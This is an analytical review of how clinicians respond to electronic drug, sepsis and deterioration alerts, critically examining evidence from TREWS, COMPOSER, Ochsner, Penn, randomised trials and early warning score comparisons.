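The kidney study also fits the idea that alert volume matters. Prescribers who triggered more than 20 of these alerts in three years overrode 90.5% of them, while the rest overrode 70%. But the prescribers who overrode alerts most often were only slightly less likely than others to do so appropriately. If they had stopped thinking about the alerts, the difference would probably have been larger.

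A doctor can override an alert and still follow its advice. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of interaction alerts. The two most common reasons, which together made up 60%, were that the doctor would monitor the patient or adjust the dose "as recommended". If those doctors did so, they were following the alert's advice. O'Sullivan and colleagues rightly say that we can learn little about fatigue from "will monitor", because a doctor can also pick it just to close the window.

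Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that US clinicians dismissed 57.6 million alerts about possible drug harms in 2014, 5.5 million of them inappropriately, and that about 196,600 patients were harmed as a result. That is roughly one patient harmed for every 290 dismissals. A doctor could dismiss alerts for months without seeing a patient harmed, which helps explain why the habit lasts.

It is unclear whether the alerts prevent much harm overall. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a systematic review of research up to the end of 2024, found only eight studies comparing care with and without interaction alerts, and calls their impact on patients unproven.

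### What carries over to sepsis alerts

The volume of alerts probably affects how doctors respond to AI alerts. A sepsis alert competes for attention with everything else on the screen, and Murad's results suggest that doctors respond less to an alert when they have recently seen many others. A hospital could therefore improve its sepsis model and still get a weaker response if it added enough reminders about other things.

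The 2026 review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers alerts that are more like those for sepsis. They come from devices that notify nurses when a patient's vital signs change. Of 48 studies that examined the alerts, 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones. Staff often dealt with false alarms, and some ignored alarms or switched them off.

The percentages for medication alerts, however, are a poor guide to how often staff should override sepsis alerts. A doctor can often judge a warning about two drugs from the screen, because it names the drugs and she knows why she ordered them. Judging a sepsis alert may require a visit to the bedside, so each check takes more time. Dismissing a sepsis alert can also mean that nobody considers the patient at all, whereas a doctor who overrides a drug alert has already considered the order.

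Ancker and colleagues suggest cutting repeated alerts to reduce fatigue. This is fairly safe for drug interaction warnings, since a second warning about the same two drugs usually adds nothing. Sepsis alerts need more care, because a second alert may mean that the patient has got worse since the first, and a silencing period can hide it.

### Measuring fatigue

Frequent alerts do not always make clinicians stop paying attention, though clinicians and researchers often infer alert fatigue from the number of alerts alone. In MedCity News, Anand Habib, a doctor in San Francisco, gave an example of what he considered alert fatigue: Epic's sepsis model raised alerts two or three times a day about a man whose lung disease caused breathlessness and a racing heart. Habib said the alerts distressed the nurses, who wondered whether they were failing the patient. The alerts were a burden, but the nurses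 were still taking them seriously.

In *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems*, researchers asked staff at Australian hospitals how effective their medication alerts were. Eight of the 17 respondents answered negatively, and some blamed alert fatigue, but none offered evidence for their assessment.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure alert fatigue. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy, which assumes that more alerts mean more fatigue. Researchers need to show this, since clinicians can get many alerts and still answer them carefully.

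Override rates are more informative, but they don't show whether staff dismiss alerts from judgement or habit. Suppose two wards each get Michigan's 188 alerts, 25 of them true, and each dismisses 90%. Staff on the first ward click through them without reading, while staff on the second consider each alert and pick out 15 of the true ones.

| | Clicking without reading | Considering each alert |
|---|---|---|
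| Alerts dismissed | 169 of 188 (90%) | 169 of 188 (90%) |
| Dismissals later judged right | 147 of 169 (87%) | 159 of 169 (94%) |
| True alerts missed | 22 of 25 (88%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |

The wards have identical dismissal rates. Chart review, the usual way of judging whether overrides are appropriate, shows only a slight difference between them, because when most alerts are false even a careless dismissal is usually right. The difference is clear only in the share of true alerts that staff missed. That share is also the hardest of these figures to obtain, since the hospital must determine who had sepsis and whether staff were already treating it.

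Time spent on an alert is easy to record and can show which alerts people never read. But a doctor who knows the patient well may dismiss an alert in one second, and an alert may stay open for two minutes because someone has walked away from the computer. Asking clinicians about fatigue can also mislead, because people who dismiss every alert may not feel tired of them. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* explained that doctors there did not rely on the existing alerts, "so there's no fatigue".

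Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. This is better than counting alerts because it distinguishes a doctor who rejects false alerts from one who has begun to miss true ones. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the measure. It would also miss clinicians who were already worn out by other alerts when the baseline began, as Ancker's clinicians may have been.

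### What has reduced it

Some evidence suggests that removing low-value alerts may help. Ancker and colleagues cite a chart review of drug-interaction alerts in which the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time. They also cite a before-and-after study at a children's hospital, where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts.

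The override rate could have fallen without the pharmacists paying more attention. Suppose they override 93 of 100 alerts. If the hospital removes 50 that they always override, the rate drops from 93% to 86% even if they treat the remaining alerts as before. Removing those alerts is still worthwhile because it spares them 50 pointless interruptions. But to show that attention improved, a study would need to track responses to the same important alerts before and after the change. The 2024 meta-analysis found that override rates stayed high even where hospitals had substantially reduced the number of alerts.

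Hospitals can also tier alerts by severity, interrupting doctors only for the most dangerous problems and showing the rest less prominently or not at all. Wang and colleagues cite a 2009 study that reported doctors complied more often with tiered interaction alerts. Tiering makes sense under the rational-response rule because acting on a severe problem has a greater benefit. But Ray and colleagues warn that the right fix depends on the cause. If doctors underestimate a particular danger, emphasising its severity may help more than making the alert fire less often. Reducing alerts can also hide true warnings.

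Tailoring alerts to a person's role should help because many alerts reach people who cannot act on them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert about medicines a patient took before admission, which fired if a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished checking it. Another alert, meant for staff admitting patients, also reached outpatient clinicians who opened the record. Correcting such errors removes interruptions without hiding alerts from the people who need them. In *Using the Electronic Health Record User Context in Clinical Decision Support Criteria*, Salmasian, Rubins and Bates (2022) examined restricting alerts based on the location staff choose when they log in, but said researchers had not rigorously studied the effects of doing so.

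Role may also affect how people respond to alerts that do concern them. Nurse practitioners in Ancker's study were over four times as likely as doctors to accept drug alerts after adjustment, although both groups accepted fewer than 1% of them. The researchers suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely or have less training in pharmacology. If they have less training, they could learn something from an alert that a doctor already knew.

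Making an alert passive reduces interruptions, but clinicians may respond to it less. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians responded much more to interruptive alerts about smoking than to passive ones. Postponing the interruptive alert saved them no time, partly because it came back, so the researchers suggest waiting longer before showing it again or limiting alerts to two or three per visit.

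Most of this research measures clicks on alerts. O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies, 18 of which reported on ways to reduce fatigue, but only five of the 44 assessed clinical outcomes. A hospital that cuts its alerts can be fairly confident that it will interrupt staff less, but it has much less evidence that patients will be safer.

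## What clinicians did with deployed sepsis alerts

Clinicians at Johns Hopkins answered 89% of sepsis alerts, while Ochsner Health in Louisiana reports that action followed for 16% of patients. These figures count different things, so they do not show which hospital's staff took the alerts more seriously.

The table covers four systems for adult patients. Johns Hopkins built TREWS. The University of California San Diego built COMPOSER. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) evaluates COMPOSER in two emergency departments. Ochsner built its own alerts on top of Epic's first model, as *Alert to Action* (Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues, 2023) describes. The University of Pennsylvania (Penn) built Early Warning System 2.0, which Giannini, Ginestra and colleagues (2019) studied. "Prescribers" here means doctors and other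 staff who can order treatment, such as nurse practitioners.

| System | Recipient | Counted out of | Answered | Acted on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Prescribers | 31,591 flagged encounters | 89% | Sepsis confirmed in 38% of those answered | Fewer deaths where a prescriber confirmed within three hours |
| COMPOSER | Emergency nurses | About 235 alerts a month | 94% | Nurse would notify a doctor at once: about 55% | Sepsis mortality 9.5%, against 11.4% predicted |
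| Ochsner | Ward nurses and prescribers | 237 patients who screened positive | 97% | Treatment protocol started: 16% | No patient outcomes in the results |
| Penn | Nurses, prescribers and a rapid response coordinator | Surveys about 362 alerts | Survey only | Changed care: 30% of nurses, 9% of prescribers | No significant difference in mortality |

### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) screened 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020. When it flagged a patient, a prescriber could open a page in the record, see the analysis behind the alert and enter whether the patient had sepsis. Prescribers did not confirm sepsis in 62% of the encounters where they responded to the alert, and most of these responses were overrides in the strict sense.

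Prescribers answered 53% of the alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours. They answered about one in six later than that, when they may already have chosen a treatment and just been completing the record.

Before the launch, educators at the hospitals explained the tool to staff and recruited local clinicians to champion it, and a small group of users tried it. The alerts were fairly accurate, since about a quarter of the flagged encounters involved sepsis. At one community hospital, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS replaced a pop-up that fired whenever a patient met a simple rule based on signs of inflammation and organ trouble. Staff there may have been comparing the new alert with one they liked less.

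Prompt responses to alerts depended more on the prescriber than on the patient. Among septic patients who had no antibiotic order before the alert, emergency department staff were about 22% more likely than other prescribers to respond within three hours. Prescribers who had recently responded to another alert were also more likely to do so. Prompt responses were less likely when there had been many alerts in the previous day, which fits the research on alert volume. Age over 70 was the only patient characteristic that made a significant difference.

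Roy Adams and colleagues published the best-known finding about TREWS in 2022. When a prescriber confirmed the alert within three hours, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did, after adjustment for differences between the patients. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that the finding comes from a larger group of 590,736 monitored patients, of whom 6,877 had sepsis and triggered an alert before anyone started antibiotics.

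Every patient in that comparison had an alert, but the confirmations weren't randomly assigned. One patient with sepsis might have a fever, low blood pressure and an obvious urinary infection, so her doctor confirms the alert within ten minutes. Another might have sepsis with liver failure, no fever and worsening kidneys, and his doctor blames the liver and dismisses the alert. The second patient is more likely to die whether or not his doctor confirms the alert.

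In the TREWS records, prescribers were more likely to dismiss alerts about septic patients who lacked the key symptoms or were more severely ill overall, so the unconfirmed group probably contained more of the hard cases. Statistical adjustment can correct for recorded illness, but not for whatever else made a doctor hesitate. Prompt confirmation may also reflect a quieter shift or a more attentive team, and either could help patients without any alert.

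Antibiotic timing has the same problem. When prescribers promptly confirmed sepsis, the first antibiotic order came 1.85 hours sooner than when they dismissed the alert or left it unanswered. But a doctor who has just recorded that a patient has sepsis would naturally order antibiotics sooner than one who has recorded the opposite, so the gap combines any effect of the alert with the effect of the doctor believing the diagnosis. A better comparison, between prompt answers of either kind and no prompt answer, found a gap of 1.12 hours, though it too compares different doctors on different days.

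### COMPOSER and the deaths that did not happen

In San Diego, the alert went to nurses. Boussina's team reasoned that an emergency doctor with 15 to 20 patients might not open the right chart in time to see it, whereas nurses open charts constantly. Nurses could answer that they would notify a doctor immediately, that treatment was already under way, or that they did not suspect an infection.

To avoid false alarms, the model is designed not to score patients who differ too much from those in its training data. Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts per month. Nurses closed only 5.9% of alerts without answering, and that share held steady over the five-month study.

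That steadiness is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the alerts would not cause alert fatigue. The average nurse saw about eight of them in five months, whereas the Singapore doctors who learned to click through catheter alerts in two or three seconds had seen dozens.

Mortality among septic patients was 9.49% after the launch. Boussina and colleagues estimated that it would have been 11.39% without the alert, which they credit with reducing mortality by 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) and saving 22 lives.

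More than half of this reduction depends on the forecast. Mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so the observed fall was only about 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points come from a statistical model's forecast that mortality was about to rise. The forecast may be right, because the model accounted for seasonal changes and how ill the patients were. But both departments switched the alert on, so there was no comparison group without it to check the forecast against.

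The improvements in care also look small beside the improvement in survival. The share of septic patients who received all the recommended tests and treatments rose by 5 points, from an expected 48.4% to 53.4%. With 1,152 septic patients, that is about 58 more people. If all 22 lives saved were among them, complete care would have saved more than one in three. Some patients may have benefited from faster antibiotics without receiving the whole set, and staff may have become more watchful generally, but the survival gain still seems large for the measured changes in treatment.

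Mortality fell significantly at the hospital that mainly serves poorer patients, but not at the one that takes the most complex cases. The alert may be more useful where sepsis is easier to miss, but with only two sites this is a guess.

The team attributes the benefit to nurses telling doctors sooner. Septic patients whose nurse promised to notify a doctor did get antibiotics earlier. In a worked example for an 80-year-old man, the expected time from arrival to antibiotics was 7.7 hours if the nurse answered that she would notify a doctor and 14.5 hours if she answered "no infection suspected".

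However, the answer "treatment already in progress" was associated with almost the same advantage as the promise to notify a doctor, with estimates of 19 and 20 hours sooner than the reference category. An alert can hardly have sped up treatment that staff had already begun. Nurses' answers evidently reflected how obvious each patient's sepsis was, which could explain much of the difference in timing.

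### Ochsner's 16%

At Ochsner, a nurse who received the alert had to answer, in order, whether the symptoms suggested infection, whether at least two listed signs were present, and whether there was new organ dysfunction. The alert displayed the relevant vital signs and laboratory results beside the questions. If all three answers were yes, a prompt appeared to start a sepsis protocol, under which nurses could order a lactate test themselves. Any "no" silenced the alert for 24 hours, compared with six hours after a low score at Mott.

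Across 14 hospitals in six months of 2022, staff began 1,959 of these screenings. They answered yes to all three questions for 237 patients and started the protocol for 39 of them, which is the reported 16.46%. Fixler and colleagues set this beside the average for all of Ochsner's pop-up alerts, on every subject, and conclude that the sepsis tools got a better response. Action followed 8.7% of all alerts in March and 12.2% in September. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures, 8.4% and 12.1%.)

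The sepsis figure can't be compared with the figure for all alerts, because it counts only patients for whom a clinician had already agreed three times that sepsis was likely, while the figure for all alerts includes every irrelevant one. The 16% also badly understates how many of the 237 patients got treatment, because staff recorded that 182 were already receiving appropriate care.

| Counted as a response | Out of | Rate |
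|---|---|---|
| Protocol started | 1,959 screenings begun | 2% |
| Protocol started | 237 patients who screened positive | 16% |
| Protocol started | 55 of those not recorded as already treated | 71% |
| Protocol started or patient already treated | 237 patients who screened positive | 93% |

The 71% is the most useful of these figures for judging how staff responded to the alerts, because it excludes patients who needed nothing new. It still depends on staff having been truthful about the 182, and choosing "patient receiving appropriate management" was also a quick way to get past the prompt.

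The table suggests that the alert itself was of limited use. More than three-quarters of the patients who screened positive already had treatment, much like the correctly flagged patients in Michigan's study of the same model. Staff began 1,959 screenings and started 39 protocols, or about 50 screenings per protocol. That might be worthwhile if those 39 patients would otherwise have waited hours for treatment, but the results do not include their outcomes.

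The rate rose from 8.7% to 12.2% over the same months that the number of pop-ups per day fell. That fall can raise the rate by itself, so the rise is not evidence about sepsis alerts either.

### Penn's accurate but unpopular alert

Penn set its system to produce only about ten alerts a day across three hospitals. In validation, the model had a PPV of 29%, higher than version 2 of Epic's model achieved at any of the four sites in the 2026 study, though Penn used a different definition of sepsis. The trade-off was a sensitivity of 26%. Nurses received the alert in the record, and the patient's prescriber and a rapid response coordinator got text messages. They had to assess the patient at the bedside, but Penn required no particular treatment.

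Giannini's team ran the model silently at two of the hospitals for about six months and then with alerts for eight months. They compared 1,540 flagged patients from the silent period with 2,137 from the alert period. Clinicians ordered slightly more lactate tests and gave slightly more intravenous fluid once they could see the alerts. They did not start antibiotics significantly more often or sooner, and mortality did not change significantly.

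More promisingly, among flagged patients whom clinicians did not yet suspect of having sepsis, those who went to intensive care got there a median of 8 hours after the alert, compared with 24 hours in the silent period. But patients in this group were no more likely to enter intensive care or to survive than those in the silent period. Some may have needed intensive care for a reason other than sepsis.

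Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues (2019), in *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, surveyed the staff involved over six weeks. Within six hours of an alert, 42% of nurses and 16% of prescribers called it helpful, and they describe clinicians' overall view of the system as poor. In an interim report, *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, only 20% of nurses and 10% of prescribers had found anything new about the patient after responding.

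The timing of the alerts probably contributed. Only 11% of flagged patients met the study's criteria for severe sepsis or septic shock when the alert fired, and 30% met them within 48 hours. A doctor who went to the bedside right away would often have found a patient who did not look septic. In the interim survey, 33% of prescribers found the alert helpful after 48 hours, up from 13% at six hours. But only 30 prescribers answered the later survey, and those who had changed their minds may have been more willing to reply.

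The same survey is a reason to treat clinicians' accounts with caution. About two-thirds of prescribers said they had thought the patient was septic at the time of the alert, but according to patient records, only 27% of patients flagged during the alert period had at least two of the orders normally placed when sepsis is suspected. The two figures need not match, because the survey covers fewer patients. Still, doctors who answer several hours later may remember being more suspicious than they were.

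Penn's previous system, which used a simple rule, led to changes in management more often than the new one. *Clinicians Are Skeptical of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis* reports that the older system's alerts did so in about half of cases, although staff considered the patient stable about 80% of the time. The comparison is limited because fewer than half of the surveys came back and the two systems sent their alerts at different stages of illness. Even so, it gives hospitals reason to doubt that staff will change what they do simply because a new model is more accurate.

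### Comparing visible alerts with hidden ones

Hiding an alert for some patients is the most direct way to learn whether it changes care. MetroHealth in Cleveland did this with Epic's first sepsis model from August to December 2019. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues randomly assigned adults arriving at the emergency department to standard care, either alone or with a sepsis flag in the record and a notification to the department's pharmacist (*Improving timeliness of antibiotic administration*). The model also ran for the group receiving standard care alone, but the software silenced its alerts. The final analysis covered 285 septic patients with visible alerts and 313 without, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*.

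The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them. Patients in the alert group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other patients. Hospital Healthcare reports that neither length of stay nor deaths in hospital differed significantly between the groups.

This is the best evidence in favour of Epic's first model, and it deserves more weight than the company's before-and-after figures. But it is evidence for a flag and a pharmacist together. A pharmacist who knows that a patient may be septic can have the drug ready or ring the doctor to ask about it, so a hospital that installs the flag alone may not save 42 minutes. The study may also underestimate the benefit, because the same doctors treated both groups and the visible flags could have made them quicker to think of sepsis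 in everyone.

Epic said in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that MetroHealth ended the study early and turned the flags on for all patients. Stopping a small trial early tends to exaggerate its benefits if it is stopped because the results look good.

In Stanford's randomised evaluation of a severe sepsis alert, by contrast, doctors did not order new antibiotics within three hours significantly more often when the alert was sent than when it was hidden. The alert used vital signs, laboratory results and doctors' orders, and went by text page to "crisis nurses", who are trained in intensive care and circulate through the hospital to help with deteriorating patients. The lack of effect is informative because many critics of pop-ups recommend something close to this approach, in which an expert nurse with time to respond receives the alert. One possible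 reason for the result is that an alert based partly on doctors' orders will often fire after a doctor has begun to suspect sepsis.

Two other randomised studies also disagree. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that a machine-learning alert in a Thai hospital raised the share of septic patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median wait fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46, because most patients there were already getting treatment quickly. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a study in which Scott and colleagues switched on visible decision support for septic shock at different sites in random order. In that study, 39.0% of patients got early treatment in one condition and 38.9% in the other, and the support made no material difference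 to shock or antibiotic timing.

The largest trial, SCREEN, included 60,055 patients, and deaths fell by about 15% in relative terms. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes its stepped-wedge design, in which all wards start without the alert and switch it on in random order. During the rollout, researchers can compare wards that have the alert with wards still waiting for it. This guards against mistaking a general improvement for an effect of the alert, a protection that a simple before-and-after study like COMPOSER's lacks.

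Of these trials, SCREEN showed the clearest effect on deaths, even though its alert used the crude qSOFA score. The staff training that came with the alert may have mattered more than the score.

The MetroHealth study was also small, with about 300 patients in each group. If 10% of septic patients die without an alert and 8.5% die with one (a 15% relative reduction), a trial would need nearly 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. MetroHealth's finding of no significant difference in deaths is therefore compatible with a worthwhile benefit or with none.

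Few randomised trials have tested sepsis alerts. Only one of the 22 studies in the meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* was randomised.

### A vendor's model in two children's emergency departments

Before-and-after studies have a further weakness when the alert affects who counts as septic. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports what happened when a children's health system introduced the model. When a child's score passed the threshold, the nurse received an interruptive alert, and staff then called a huddle to consider whether the child had sepsis.

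The average time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a drop of borderline statistical significance. Children got their first dose of intravenous fluid about 17 minutes sooner. The share of septic children who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Meanwhile, the share of visits classified as sepsis rose by about a fifth, from 0.28% to 0.34%. The children in the later period may have been sicker. But if the huddles led doctors to recognise or treat milder cases that nobody would have labelled as sepsis before, mortality among "septic" children would fall even if no child's chances had improved. For example, adding 200 mild cases with no deaths to the original 741 would lower mortality from 6.1% to 4.8%.

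The model also performed worse than the vendor had reported once the researchers accounted for the threshold in use and the timing of alerts. Patients still received fluids faster, which is an improvement in the process of care, but the study cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the huddles.

### Reasons clinicians give for dismissing alerts

Clinicians' explanations help fill gaps in the logs. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) reports a particularly detailed survey, which in March 2022 asked 673 trainee doctors at Penn State's medical centre in Hershey, Pennsylvania, about a sepsis alert in the hospital's Cerner record system. The alert used fixed rules about inflammation and organ dysfunction, so the trainees' complaints about it are not about machine learning.

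Of the 80 respondents who knew the alert, 67 found it or its companion ordering tool unhelpful. They could choose several reasons:

| Reason | Share of the 67 |
|---|---|
| Alerts about patients who were not septic | 75% |
| Alerts about patients already being treated | 69% |
| Too many alerts | 67% |
| Alert appeared at the wrong moment, on opening the chart | 51% |
| Ordering tool cumbersome | 30% |

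The first two reasons are judgements about the patient. The fourth does not depend on whether the alert is right, so a more accurate model would not fix it.

The design of the alert made these judgements hard to record. Doctors could open the chart without acting, open the ordering tool, or document why the patient did not need treatment. The listed reasons included a non-infectious cause, recent surgery and a plan for comfort care, but not that the patient was already being treated for sepsis. A doctor whose patient was on the right antibiotics therefore had to give a misleading reason or open the chart without giving one. Documenting a reason silenced the alert for a while, but the screen did not show this, and 45% of those who knew about the alert did not know they could suppress it.

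A third also reported hearing about the same alert from a nurse. This could be a useful safeguard against missed alerts, but a nuisance for a doctor who has already seen the alert.

Only 92 trainees (13.7%) replied, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to take part. Seventeen of the 92 worked in paediatrics, although the alert covered only adults. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how widespread each complaint was, but the flaws in the alert's design are real regardless of who replied. Although 88% of the 67 supported switching the alert off temporarily, just over half of all respondents thought a well-designed tool could improve care.

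Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News that the company's own model flagged 27% fewer patients than the inflammation criteria that alerts like this one rely on. That would reduce the number of alerts, but it may not change doctors' minds if they object to most of the alerts they see.

Owoyemi and colleagues found similar complaints among the ten Chicago clinicians who used version 1 of Epic's model, but the clinicians valued it for new admissions, whom they did not yet know. They considered it counterproductive after operations, because it predictably fired for patients whose vital signs were abnormal from the surgery. They wanted alerts at a workstation, since one that appeared on a mobile computer during an emergency was a serious distraction.

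One of their complaints was that they could not review the patient's chart without first leaving the alert. One doctor routinely checked the chart before deciding how to respond. A log at that hospital could therefore count an alert as dismissed when a doctor had closed it only to check the chart.

### How far response rates reveal judgement

A high answer rate does not show that anyone thought about the alerts. San Diego's nurses answered 94% of their alerts, but a nurse can choose "will notify MD immediately" because it is the safest answer to have on record, and then get called away before contacting the doctor.

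The TREWS data allow a better test because they include both the prescriber's answer and a later classification of whether the patient had sepsis. The published totals can be used to reconstruct roughly what happened in the 28,243 encounters where prescribers answered the alert.

| | Later classified as sepsis | Not sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriber confirmed sepsis | 5,388 | About 5,260 |
| Prescriber did not confirm | About 2,200 | About 15,400 |

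Prescribers confirmed 71% of the alerts about septic patients and about 25% of the others. If they had clicked at random, they would have confirmed 38% of both, so as a group they were clearly distinguishing septic patients from the rest. About 87% of their overrides were appropriate, meaning that the patient was not septic. If they had overridden every alert, 73% of the overrides would have been appropriate.

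Some of the apparent mistakes may not have been mistakes. The screen recorded whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, so a prescriber was correct to answer no for a patient who became septic the next day. Prescribers' own orders also help determine which patients are classified as septic.

A stricter count partly avoids this problem. It includes only septic patients whose alerts were answered within three hours and who then received antibiotics for at least four days, or until they died or moved to another hospital. Prescribers dismissed 712 of these 2,463 alerts, or 29%. In those cases someone eventually decided that the patient needed serious treatment for infection, though the need may not have been apparent when the alert fired.

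The published averages over 1,965 prescribers could also reflect either fairly careful judgment by everyone or a large minority not judging the alerts at all. For example, if 58% of the answers came from people who considered each alert and were right nine times in ten, and the other 42% came from colleagues who confirmed 45% of their alerts without reading them, the overall figures would be the same: 71% of septic patients confirmed and 25% of the rest.

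The time of day is the strongest hint that something other than the patient influenced prescribers' answers. Prescribers were more likely to dismiss alerts about septic patients between 3 pm and 7 am than during the day shift, even after the researchers adjusted for how the patients presented. Emergency departments are usually busiest in the evening, and dismissing an alert may have seemed quicker than completing the page. Staff on later shifts may also have known less about their patients, or have preferred to leave doubtful cases to the day team. Prescribers probably dismissed some alerts at night that they would have confirmed during the day shift.

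Prescribers who had recently dealt with a TREWS alert were less likely to dismiss one about a septic patient, the opposite of what alert fatigue alone would produce. They may have learned from practice which alerts to take seriously. Those who kept using the tool may also have trusted it from the start, and trust alone would lead them to confirm more alerts, both true and false.

Telling these explanations apart also requires data on the false alerts. If experienced users confirmed more alerts for patients with sepsis but no more for the others, their judgement was better. If they confirmed more of both, they were just more willing to agree, and patients without sepsis would have received unnecessary antibiotics. The TREWS researchers had no measure of overprescribing, and Boussina's team did not examine how the alerts affected patients who turned out not to have sepsis.

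## Responses to deterioration scores and to newer language-model alerts

A false sepsis alert can lead to unnecessary antibiotics. A false alert from a deterioration score is usually less harmful, because the score estimates the risk that a patient will get worse for any reason and does not indicate a specific treatment. The man on the surgical ward could have a high score because he is bleeding, has a clot in his lung or has had too much morphine, so at first his nurse and doctor can only assess him.

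Because the alert recommends only an assessment, a doctor overrides it only if she decides that the patient does not need one. A log of her orders may not show whether she did the assessment.

Deterioration is easier to record than sepsis because studies commonly count deaths on the ward and transfers to intensive care. But clinicians decide when to transfer patients, so an alert can influence the outcome used to judge it, as it can with sepsis.

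### Six scores on the same patients

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. Three were proprietary AI models: the Epic Deterioration Index (EDI), the Rothman Index and eCART. The others were NEWS, NEWS2 and the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), which are public, point-based scores that a nurse can calculate by hand. In 4.6% of stays, the patient died on a ward or went from a ward to intensive care.

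eCART predicted deterioration within 24 hours with an AUROC of 0.90. NEWS, NEWS2 and the Rothman Index were at about 0.83, the EDI at 0.81 and MEWS at 0.76. The researchers compared alert volumes at the two usual NEWS thresholds, 5 for moderate risk and 7 for high risk, and matched the other scores to these as closely as they could. The table gives their counts as rates per 1,000 stays, of which 46 involved deterioration.

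| Score | Flagged, moderate risk | Cases caught | Flagged, high risk | Cases caught | Median warning, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 203 | 39 | 129 | 35 | 11 hours |
| NEWS | 318 | 39 | 142 | 31 | 8 hours |
| NEWS2 | 295 | 38 | 139 | 30 | 6 hours |
| MEWS | 363 | 38 | 167 | 30 | 5 hours |
| EDI | 335 | 38 | 105 | 25 | 1 hour |
| Rothman Index | 210 | 33 | 80 | 22 | 0 hours |

At the moderate threshold, staff using the EDI would have to assess about nine flagged patients for each one who deteriorated, compared with eight for NEWS and five for eCART. At the high threshold, the EDI flagged fewer patients than NEWS but missed more of those who deteriorated (46% compared with 33%).

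The median warning times understate how far ahead the scores warned staff in the cases they caught, because the researchers counted each missed case as zero hours of warning. The Rothman Index missed more than half of the cases, so its median had to be zero. The EDI's median of one hour also mostly reflects its misses.

At least one author is affiliated with AgileMD, which sells eCART and gains from both eCART's lead and the EDI's poor showing. Two of three earlier academic studies found that the EDI did better than NEWS. Edelson and colleagues reply that one of these counted calls to the rapid response team as deterioration, and that staff who could see a high EDI may have been quicker to make such calls. Their own study has a similar weakness that disadvantages the EDI, because the EDI was running live at Yale and any transfers it helped prevent would count against it. Somewhat reassuringly,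 the results were similar at hospitals that sent alerts to staff phones and those that did not. The study also doesn't show how many of the flagged patients staff already knew were getting worse.

### Three routes from the score to the bedside

Hospitals differ as much in who hears about a high score as in which score they use.

| | Kaiser Permanente | Stanford | RWJBarnabas |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to get the alert | Nurses working remotely | The patient's own nurse and doctor | The rapid response team |
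| Next step | Chart review, then a call to the hospital's rapid response nurse | Joint review with a checklist | Evaluation by the team, for some patients |
| Comparison | Hospitals that had not yet started | Patients just below the threshold | The same health system before the change |
| Deaths | Fewer | No clear difference | Fewer |

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes a model that Kaiser Permanente, a health system, built itself for its hospitals in northern California. Clinicians at two pilot hospitals could see the scores on a dashboard, but Kaiser hid them from staff at the other 19 to limit alert fatigue. When a patient's risk of deteriorating within 12 hours reached 8%, a remote nurse read the chart and contacted the hospital's rapid response nurse, who assessed the patient and called the doctor. The doctor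 could start a rescue plan, ask for palliative care or do both. The remote nurse then kept track of the case.

The workload was modest, with about one new alert a day for every 35 patients, but at that threshold the model detected only 49% of deteriorations. The rapid response nurses were on duty 24 hours a day and had no patients of their own.

At hospitals where the programme was running, 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of reaching the threshold, compared with 20.4% where it was not. After adjustment, the relative risk of death was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). The hospitals started at different times between 2016 and 2019, so Escobar's team could allow for a general fall in mortality better than a simple before-and-after study can. But only the first three hospitals started in random order. The others started when staff were available to set the programme up, and a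 hospital that is ready for a new programme may be improving in other ways.

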